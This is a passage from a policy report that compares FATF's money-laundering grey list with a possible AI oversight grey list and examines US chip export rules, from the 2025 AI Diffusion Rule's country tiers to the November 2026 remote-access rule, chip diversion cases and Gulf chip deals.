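It is hard to know how much credit FATF deserves for keeping the two separate. Its members include China, India and Saudi Arabia, and because it decides by consensus, a few reluctant governments could have prevented a listing whatever the evidence. The EU has more freedom because the European Commission identifies high-risk countries under the EU's own law, as the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains. The Commission added Russia to the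 EU's list in December 2025.

Iran's and North Korea's records on money laundering would keep them on the blacklist even if they were not adversaries of several leading FATF members. According to the FATF statement reprinted by the Government of Bermuda (2026), Iran reported to FATF five times in 2024 and 2025, but the status of its action plan did not materially change.

### Why banks react to a list that asks for so little

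FATF says it does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries. It also warns against "derisking", which means cutting off whole classes of customers instead of judging them individually. Banks still act on the list, partly because their regulators tell them to pay attention to it.

In the Bahamas, for example, the financial regulator encourages firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments even though FATF does not call for extra checks (Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026)). The US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their policies (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). The EU goes further and makes extra checks compulsory for the countries on its own lists, which use FATF's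 as a starting point. U4 describes a similar British rule. A listing that carries no sanction from FATF can thus create legal duties in some of the world's largest financial markets.

Banks also have a commercial reason to withdraw. In a hypothetical example, a large New York bank earns $200,000 a year from an account that a small foreign bank uses to make payments in dollars. Ordinary checks cost $50,000 a year. The New York bank also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that dirty money will pass through the account and lead to a $100 million penalty, an expected cost of $100,000. That leaves a profit of $50,000. If grey-listing triples the cost of checks, the profit becomes a loss of $50,000, and the bank closes the account even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

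Banks have reason to fear penalties. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its American anti-money-laundering controls. A small account brings in too little to justify much risk of such a penalty.

Public lenders can add to the pressure on listed countries. According to U4, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made leaving the grey list a condition of a proposed $6 billion bailout for Pakistan, which FATF had listed in 2018. Pakistan relied heavily on such loans, so it had more to lose than most listed countries.

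### Measuring the effect on money

The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors move money away from a listed country, and that its government changes its laws to get the money back. She calls this process market enforcement. Her 2019 study, which U4 summarises, found that the amount listed countries' banks owed to banks abroad fell by a large and statistically significant amount after a listing, as one would expect if international banks were withdrawing. Listed countries were also quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, which supports her claim that governments respond by changing their laws.

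The most quoted number comes from Kida and Paetzold's 2021 working paper for the IMF. They used machine learning to estimate the effect of grey-listing on capital inflows, the money that foreigners lend to or invest in a country. Inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment, such as buying a factory, fell by 3% of GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%. For a country with a GDP of $50 billion, the total would be $3.8 billion a year. (People sometimes misread this as a 7.6% fall in GDP itself.)

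That estimate is probably too high to use as a general rule. Many emerging economies attract less than 7.6% of GDP from abroad in an ordinary year, so they could lose that much only if foreigners also withdrew money they had already invested. The effect of listing is also difficult to isolate. U4 cites Delport, who argues that the problems behind a listing may cause the losses, and that investors may already have noticed those problems. For instance, a corruption scandal could both frighten investors and lead to a bad evaluation.

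Other studies find smaller effects or none. Collin and colleagues (2016) found that newly grey-listed countries received about 10% fewer bank-to-bank payments from abroad. The decline was more likely in payments from countries whose own money-laundering controls were weak, which is surprising if strict banks lead the withdrawal. Perhaps banks in those countries feared losing their own accounts in New York or London if they kept dealing with a listed country.

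Mariani and Nel (2022) tried to predict how grey-listing would affect South Africa. They found no evidence that capital flows had contracted in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after those countries were listed. They concluded that the cost to South Africa would probably be modest, and that a later move to the blacklist was the greater danger. South African business leaders had feared that a long stay on the grey list could cost up to 3% of GDP, while the rating agency S&P expected a "muted" effect on the country's banks.

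FATF's wording may also matter. De Koker and colleagues (2023) found stronger reactions between 2000 and 2006, when FATF called countries "non-compliant". FATF has since softened its language, partly to avoid frightening markets more than necessary. The study still found that grey-listed countries grew more slowly and received less development aid.

Croatia, often cited as a country unharmed by listing, shows only that a listing need not ruin a fairly rich country. The Basel Institute notes that S&P raised Croatia's credit rating in September 2023, only months after FATF listed it. But Croatia had joined the euro that January, which would have improved its credit anyway, so the upgrade doesn't show that the listing did no harm.

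The evidence indicates that a listing hurts countries, especially those that depend on foreign banks and aid, but economists disagree about how much. Governments often act as though the harm were large. The threat of a listing led South Africa to pass new financial crime laws in December 2022, before FATF listed it, and to set aside 14 billion rand (about $740 million) for the agencies responsible.

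### New laws and less laundering

FATF's lists have a good record of changing laws. In 2022 FATF reported that satisfactory technical compliance with its standards had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. *About the FATF*, by the law firm NGM, quotes FATF's annual report for 2024–25 as putting technical compliance above 75% in all major areas. The rise of 40 percentage points in a decade is remarkable, even though many countries would have passed some of these laws without the threat of a listing.

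Researchers can't tell whether FATF's work has reduced money laundering, because the compliance figures don't measure it and nobody has a reliable yearly figure for the amount laundered. According to the Basel Institute, grades for effectiveness are on average less than half as strong as grades for technical compliance. Even a good effectiveness grade measures what the authorities do, not how much money is laundered. The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, put laundering at about 2.7% of world GDP in 2009, with a wide margin of error.

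Uganda illustrates the gap. After it was first listed, it passed money-laundering and terrorism legislation, set up a financial intelligence authority, and got off the list. FATF relisted it after an evaluation that, according to U4, rated it non-compliant with 21 of the 40 recommendations.

Action plans can also reward activity that is easy to count. The plans for Angola, Kenya and Nepal all call for more investigations or prosecutions of money laundering. This makes sense where the police never open a case, but a government in a hurry can comply by charging many minor offenders and leaving powerful ones alone. Prosecutions could also rise because there is more laundering to prosecute.

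FATF is trying to correct this. Its new round of evaluations puts more weight on effectiveness, and each country gets a list of priority actions to complete within three years. Canada and Türkiye were among the first countries evaluated in this round, in June 2026.

### Who bears the cost

When a foreign bank closes its accounts with a listed country's banks, it also harms honest customers. Migrants may find it harder to send money home, charities may struggle to pay their staff, and exporters wait longer for payment. In Mauritius, which FATF listed in 2020, extra checks delayed payments and made trade more expensive. Some customers turn to informal money dealers, who are harder for the authorities to monitor than banks, so the listing may make laundering harder to detect.

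FATF has tried to limit this harm. It asks countries to keep humanitarian aid and migrants' payments flowing, and in June 2026 it changed its standard on financial sanctions so that sanctions would not block money for basic human needs. But these are instructions to governments, and a bank can still close the account of a customer it finds unprofitable.

African countries have also made up a large share of the lists. The Basel Institute reported that more than half of the grey-listed countries in early 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa. It expected FATF's new priorities to shift the list towards richer countries. By October 2026, only four of the 18 grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan. This is mostly because nine countries in the region completed their plans in 2025 and 2026. Few rich countries have taken their place, although Kuwait joined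 the list in February 2026.

The largest financial centres have never been on the lists. Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye, all FATF members, have been on the grey list, but no G7 country has. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest technical grade for its rules on finding out who owns companies. That is a serious weakness in a country where foreigners can easily set up companies, but it counts as only one poor grade, and the current limit is 15.

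The criteria measure the quality of a country's controls and take little account of how much dirty money it handles. Suppose a major centre processes $1 trillion, of which 0.5% is criminal, and a small centre processes $10 billion, of which 10% is criminal. The major centre handles $5 billion of dirty money and the small one $1 billion, but the small one is far more likely to get bad grades. FATF prioritises large financial sectors when choosing which poorly graded countries to review, which helps a little but doesn't affect large centres with good grades.

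### An AI grey list, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for an AI grey list. The IAIO proposal and Brookings' G7 plan both draw on FATF, but neither includes a list of countries under monitoring. Still, FATF's procedure is detailed enough to work out roughly how an AI version would run.

Suppose country X is home to one frontier developer, and a group of governments has agreed on a set of standards. That is a big assumption for AI. FATF's founders agreed on money-laundering standards in less than a year, but only 16 members had to agree. Experts from three other countries visit X to assess it. They give X good grades for technical compliance because its law requires developers to report serious accidents and protect their model weights. But they give it low grades for effectiveness because the regulator has not investigated any accidents or tested whether the weights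 are secure.

X then has a year to improve in private. If it does too little, it agrees to an action plan, which might require it to hire 20 evaluators, investigate every accident reported in the previous year, and have outside specialists try to steal the weights. The group puts X on the grey list and checks its progress three times a year. After two or three years, a team visits to confirm that the regulator is doing its job, and X comes off the list.

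This timetable is too slow for AI. If X took as long to be listed as the countries FATF listed in 2026, and then stayed on the list for only two years, about three and a half years would pass between its evaluation and its removal. A developer that releases a major model every six months, as Moonshot usually does, would release seven in that time. An AI list would also need an emergency flag like ICAO's "significant safety concern".

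An action plan would suit AI better than an outright ban in other respects. It gives a government specific tasks and a way to get off the list. The American restrictions on DeepSeek have no equivalent. Because the grey list does not formally punish anyone, governments may also find it easier to agree on a listing. That matters if decisions need consensus, because the members would include the home countries of the leading developers, any of which could block a listing.

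The countries where frontier AI is developed would be the hardest to list. FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, and not listing powerful countries would be worse for AI, because frontier development is concentrated in fewer countries than banking is. An AI list might still be useful for countries that attract large data centres before they have a competent regulator.

### Who would play the banks?

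FATF's grey list has force because a cross-border payment usually needs a bank, banks are legally required to check their customers, and a bank loses very little by dropping a small one. An AI list would need companies in a similar position.

| Possible enforcer | What it could refuse | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Access to their models for customers in the listed country | Helps local developers by removing competition |
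| Cloud companies | Computers for developers in the listed country | Large developers are valuable customers, and some own their computers |
| Insurers | Cover for businesses that use the listed country's models | Many users have no such cover |
| Investors | Money for developers in the listed country | Other investors or the state may replace them |
| Regulated businesses | Products that use the listed country's models | They may not know which model a product contains |

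AI companies already refuse customers by country. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places they serve, and China is on neither. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking more API traffic from unsupported countries.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its access restrictions to cover ownership. Its earlier rule depended mostly on location, so a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. The new rule excludes any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported places such as China. Anthropic argued that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and might use its models to help the Chinese military or train rival models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

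The ownership rule shows that an AI company will sometimes give up substantial business without a legal order. Not all of its competitors have done the same. Constantin reported that OpenAI and Google supply Chinese companies through their Singapore units, so customers that one company turns away can go to another. Banks have the same problem in principle, but regulators in all the main financial centres make them check their customers.

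Anthropic's rule also depends on knowing who owns its customers, and FATF keeps finding that countries can't establish who owns companies. A Chinese group could hold 45% of a customer openly and another 10% through a company in a place with poor ownership records. Anthropic would see only the 45%, which is below its threshold. Anyone enforcing an AI grey list by ownership would have the same problem.

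Anthropic's rule, like the American order against DeepSeek, responds to control by a rival state and is not based on an oversight rating. AI companies would also be awkward enforcers of a real oversight rating, because they compete with developers in the listed countries and would have an interest in getting those countries listed and keeping them on the list.

Refusing customers would put pressure on the wrong people. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew from country X, businesses there would lose good tools and might complain to the government. But X's own developer, whose conduct caused the listing, would gain customers.

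Cloud companies are better placed to put pressure on that developer if it rents its computers abroad, because they know who pays and can see how much computing each customer uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

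However, a cloud company's commercial incentives would be the opposite of a bank's. Suppose X's frontier developer rents computing for $300 million a year and the cloud company keeps 30% of that, or $90 million, as profit. If the listing added $2 million to the cost of checks, the company would still make $88 million from this customer. A small firm in X that spends $20,000 on computing for a farming app would bring in only $6,000 of profit, and even a simple check could cost that much. The cloud company would therefore keep the developer that governments were worried about and drop the harmless small firm. A legal duty aimed at large training runs could avoid this, but the list would then add little to the law.

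Insurers seem a less likely substitute. They need records of past losses to set prices, and they would learn little from a country's rating about how often a particular model goes wrong. Some American insurers sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't think they can price the risk yet. They might one day charge more to cover models from listed countries, but that would affect only customers who buy cover for AI.

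Investors would have less reason to react to an AI listing than to FATF's list. Grey-listing can make it slower and more expensive to move money into and out of a country, which directly affects an investor's return. An AI listing would not affect returns directly unless other countries also stopped buying X's models. Some investors might even prefer a lightly regulated developer, at least until it had an expensive accident.

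The most promising substitutes are probably businesses that already have to assess their suppliers, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Their regulators could ask them to include a country's AI rating in their risk assessments, as the Bahamian regulator does with FATF's list. A hospital choosing between two hosted diagnostic models might then demand more evidence about the one from X, or choose the other. X's developer would lose revenue in a valuable market, and the government of X would have a reason to finish its action plan.

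Even these businesses would be weak enforcers for open-weight models. A bank has to handle each new payment, so it can stop dealing with a country at any time, but a company that downloaded a model before the listing needs no further contact with X.

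## What do US chip export rules show about sorting countries into tiers?

FATF's lists work because money has to pass through banks. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which the United States largely controls. In January 2025, the United States sorted every country into three tiers that determined how many chips buyers there could get. It never enforced the tiers, and in November 2026 it replaced them with a narrower rule. Neither rule depended on how well a country oversees AI, so they are useful precedents for enforcing an oversight rating but not for producing one.

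### Why chips offer a checkpoint

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls on commercial technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. The rule mainly controls chips, which, unlike model weights, have to be manufactured, sold and shipped. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months.

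Few companies could fill a large order for such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. American law covers chips made in Taiwan because TSMC uses American technology to produce them. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying.

A chip is harder to track than an airliner. It has no registration mark that authorities can see while it is in use, a buyer can resell it after delivery, and the person using it can be in another country. Export officials can therefore check the sale fairly well, but they know much less about what happens afterwards.

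### The three tiers of January 2025

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states. The Diffusion Rule extended it to the rest of the world, with exceptions. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

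| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 18 allies of the United States | No cap, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Middle | Most other countries | Licences likely up to a national cap, then refused |
| Barred | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Licences presumed refused |

The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. Each government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of technology to someone who is not allowed to have it. Each country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United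 States and its partners.

The middle tier grouped very different countries together. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the tier included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The caps in chips

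BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Dividing each allowance by 15,824 gives the number of H100s it would have permitted.

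| Allowance in the middle tier | TPP | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap for 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap after a security agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
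| The same company, end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count towards the national cap, so a university or a hospital could probably have easily bought the chips it needed. The cap was meant to stop a middle-tier country from building the largest training clusters.

The caps would have become tighter in practice as buyers moved to newer chips, which have a higher TPP. CSIS calculated that a national cap of 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. The total computing power would be the same, but by 2027 it would be a much smaller share of what leading developers used.

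### Exceptions for companies

The last three rows of the table show that one approved company could have held more than six times the cap for an entire country by the end of 2027, and several approved companies could have operated in the same country. To qualify, a company had to meet demanding requirements on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and record keeping, and satisfy four American government departments.

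Companies based in the top tier could get a broader approval, which would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the barred tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 each in Malaysia and India, but no more than 250,000 in total across all middle-tier countries.

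This arrangement resembles the EU's exemption of two Angolan airlines. A company could escape most of the consequences of its country's tier by proving to American officials that it was secure. Its government could double the national cap by giving assurances, but the rule stated no way for the country to move into the top tier.

### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first American attempt to license the export of model weights in general. It covered models with unpublished weights that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS intended to refuse most licences, because a single leak could give a hostile group permanent use of the model. Companies from top-tier countries could store these weights in most countries if they followed set security measures. Customers everywhere could still use the models over the internet.

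Open-weight models were exempt from the control. Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, since no one needs to steal a model when a better one is freely available. The exemption would therefore have covered more closed models whenever a better open-weight model appeared. One as strong as Kimi K3 might have exempted quite a few American models.

The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained on American-designed chips. CSIS pointed out that a foreign developer could escape the control by publishing its weights. A rule meant to limit the spread of powerful models would then have given developers a reason to spread them irreversibly.

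### Non-enforcement and repeal

In May 2025, days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The Commerce Department drafted a new rule but withdrew it in March 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described plans for a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule, which industry might see in September.

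For much of this time, companies were unsure which parts of the old system still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance saying that its non-enforcement policy had never covered buyers with headquarters or parent companies in China or the other embargoed countries. Those buyers had needed licences since 2023, before the Diffusion Rule existed.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the tiers, the caps and the control on model weights. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which is unusual because BIS normally writes its own rules.

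Meanwhile, the restrictions on the barred tier had loosened for China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed case-by-case licences for sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, on several conditions. One is that a seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The United States has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to American records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That is nearly 18 times the cap that Poland would have had, though the approved chips may not all have been delivered and may differ in power.

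### The rule of November 2026

One of the new rule's two main parts requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the grounds that chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States do not need this licence if the seller files reports. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

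The other part applies to data centres everywhere. It requires a licence to supply chips to one if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case.

This second requirement closes a gap that BIS had created. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia and use it for the same purpose.

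| Situation | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| An American cloud company orders chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | No, if the seller files reports |
| A Malaysian or British company orders chips for Malaysia | Yes |
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company orders chips | Yes, as since 2023 |
| A data centre in any country rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
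| The same data centre rents them computing only to recommend videos or products | No, under certain conditions |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

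The exemption for recommendation systems looks hard to enforce. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needs many chips to choose videos for its users, and it also develops AI models. A data centre operator can count the chips ByteDance rents much more easily than it can tell how ByteDance uses them.

### What the threshold means in chips

A data centre needs a licence when it provides more than 12,000,000 units of TPP to companies based in the listed places. In H100s, that is

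12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold, about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s by CSIS's conversion rates. Three racks of GB300s, at 72 chips each, would exceed it.

A cluster of 758 H100s is enough to train a useful model but not a frontier one. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster would need about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It would need roughly a century to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the largest in 2026.

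The threshold is also far below what Chinese companies have been renting. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 450,000 H100s, nearly 600 times the number a data centre can provide without a licence.

A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. That could work for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a model, but it would work badly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The threshold therefore restricts training more than everyday use, which fits the rule's stated concern with advanced models.

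### Headquarters instead of location

Both parts of the November rule depend on where companies are headquartered, which makes it much harder to avoid the rule by operating from another country. Under a rule based only on location, a Chinese developer could open an office in Singapore and buy chips there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the licence requirement for such companies dates from November 2023 and covers their subsidiaries in any country. The new rule applies the same test to rented computing. The developer remains covered even if it moves its office, staff and computers, as long as its ultimate parent company is in China.

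The parent company can also try to move, as Manus did. BIS tells sellers to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places, which should expose simple attempts to hide ownership. But the licence requirement depends on where the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are. A start-up that really moved both to Singapore would probably fall outside it, though China could stop the move.

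Governments could also use a headquarters test for AI safety, by restricting developers based in countries with poor oversight ratings. A developer could escape the restriction by moving its headquarters to a country with a good regulator. This would be a good outcome if the new regulator supervised the developer's work everywhere, whereas the same move looks like evasion when the restriction is about rivalry between countries.

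Companies have added their own tests, which can be looser than the law. Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider with 10,000 H100s could pass Nvidia's test while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which it would need a licence.

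### What the tiers measure

The EU provides the clearest evidence that the Diffusion Rule did not rate countries' AI oversight. All 27 member states have the same AI Act, but the rule put only ten of them, including Germany, in the top tier and left out others such as Poland, Portugal and Greece. South Korea was in the top tier a year before its AI law took effect, and the United States, which designed the system, had no general AI law.

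CSIS suggests that BIS also screened allies unofficially on whether their controls on re-exporting American technology, and their enforcement of those controls, resembled those of the United States. An ally could fall short if it lacked the staff or the will to catch smugglers. This amounts to a kind of oversight rating for customs and export control agencies rather than for AI regulators.

The November rule depends even less on alliance. It no longer requires licences based on location for Poland, but now does for Thailand and Singapore, two close American partners. The stated reason for choosing the five countries is the risk of diversion, which depends on a country's position in trade as well as on its government's conduct. Singapore is a major port with many regional offices of Chinese companies, so it would attract smugglers even with excellent enforcement. Its role as a trading hub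 is therefore harder to change than a poor aviation rating, which an authority can improve by hiring inspectors.

The exclusion for American buyers is harder to justify on grounds of diversion, since a thief could also steal chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS can inspect and punish American companies more easily, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. But that argument applies almost equally to Japanese and British companies, which get no such exclusion. The wish to help American cloud companies probably played a part.

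BIS also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These measures come closest to aviation practice because they would penalise a government for failing to supervise companies on its territory. A published standard for adequate supervision would bring them closer still.

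The Diffusion Rule touched on AI safety in two ways. BIS hoped that slowing the spread of the most advanced models would give developers time to create safeguards. The security requirements for approved companies would also have protected model weights from theft, which is a goal of the IAIO proposal too. But these requirements applied to companies, and no country could move up a tier by testing models well or investigating AI accidents.

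### Megaspeed and other diversion cases

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is the most prominent suspected case of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. At CSIS's figure of about $25,000 per H100, $12 billion would buy 480,000 chips, almost ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Singapore by 2027.

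In the official timeline reported by EconoTimes, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

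The case shows how slow enforcement can be. More than two years after the investigation began, the public still does not know whether the chips reached China. By then, much of a chip's useful life has passed. The inspection also shows that Singapore's authorities were willing to help, but Singapore was still on the November list.

Some cases have ended in convictions. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers relabelled them with the name of a fake company. A Texas firm and its owner pleaded guilty. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with lying to suppliers about where servers would end up.

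Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips the year before. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the amount of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If that is even roughly right, a large number of chips get past the physical checkpoint. The checkpoint still raises costs and makes supply unreliable, but it does not keep chips out the way the EU keeps out a banned airline.

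### Do restrictions push countries towards China?

In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the Diffusion Rule. According to Jenner & Block, they argued that it would lead countries to buy "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology. CSIS warned of a gradual loss of American control. It expected middle-tier countries to try first to join the top tier, and some of them later to build a modest set of chips, data centres and models that would depend on neither the United States nor China.

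Nobody could test this prediction directly because the caps never took effect, but indirect evidence suggests that Chinese chips were a weak alternative, at least at first. CSIS put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. The behaviour of Chinese companies is stronger evidence. If ByteDance would rather rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia than rely on Huawei's at home, Malaysian companies have little reason to prefer Huawei's.

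American pressure also makes switching to Chinese chips risky. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips could lead to criminal penalties. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. It is hard to tell from this whether the government did not want the chips or feared the American response to using them.

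Substitution is much further along with models than with chips. Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly, including in the United States, where companies face no chip limits and the government has restricted the models only in its own systems. Price explains most of this spread. Chip limits may add to the models' appeal elsewhere, because a free model is more useful to a country with few chips than the hardware to train its own. The senators were therefore probably wrong about chips in the short run, but the drift that CSIS described may happen through models.

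### What the Gulf states gave in return

Defenders of restrictions argue that countries will accept security conditions to get chips. The best evidence comes from the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both had close technological ties with China when the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to them in October 2023.

Within months, G42, the UAE's leading AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security assurances that both companies gave to the American and Emirati governments. G42 would hardly have made such substantial concessions without the prospect of American chips.

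The Trump administration made larger deals. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to America's, to protect American technology from diversion, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

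CSIS counts 35,000 GB300s as equal to about 133,000 H100s. One company therefore got more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed its whole country through ordinary licences. An approved company could eventually have had more under that rule too.

These deals suggest that restrictions win commitments, but not that tiers are needed. G42 broke with its Chinese partners before the tiers existed, and the biggest approvals came after BIS had stopped enforcing the tiers. An ordinary licence requirement gave Washington enough leverage. Negotiating deals individually also let officials ask for things unrelated to security, such as investment in the United States. A published standard would make it harder to ask for such things.

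The commitments that the governments made public covered Chinese equipment, chip diversion and access to the data centres, but not AI oversight. The UAE could keep all of them without having a regulator that tests models or investigates accidents. The United States did not ask for such a regulator, though it might have obtained one in exchange for chips.

Malaysia's experience is less encouraging for countries thinking of cooperating. In July 2025 it began to require permits, with 30 days' notice, for exports and transit of American AI chips, the kind of measure that was the Diffusion Rule's first criterion for the top tier. Sixteen months later, Malaysia was on the list of five. Its controls may have been poorly enforced, but Washington has changed its chip policy so often since January 2025 that a government can't easily know what it would gain by improving its controls. On 20 November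 2026, the day after the new rule took effect, President Trump said, "We’re not allowing data centers to go into other countries", although the rule exempts American companies that build them there.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", but it had proposed its own export controls a month earlier. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers who use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

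China's draft is surprisingly similar to the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Both restrict where a closed model may be stored but let foreigners use it over the internet. Both treat open-weight models leniently. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

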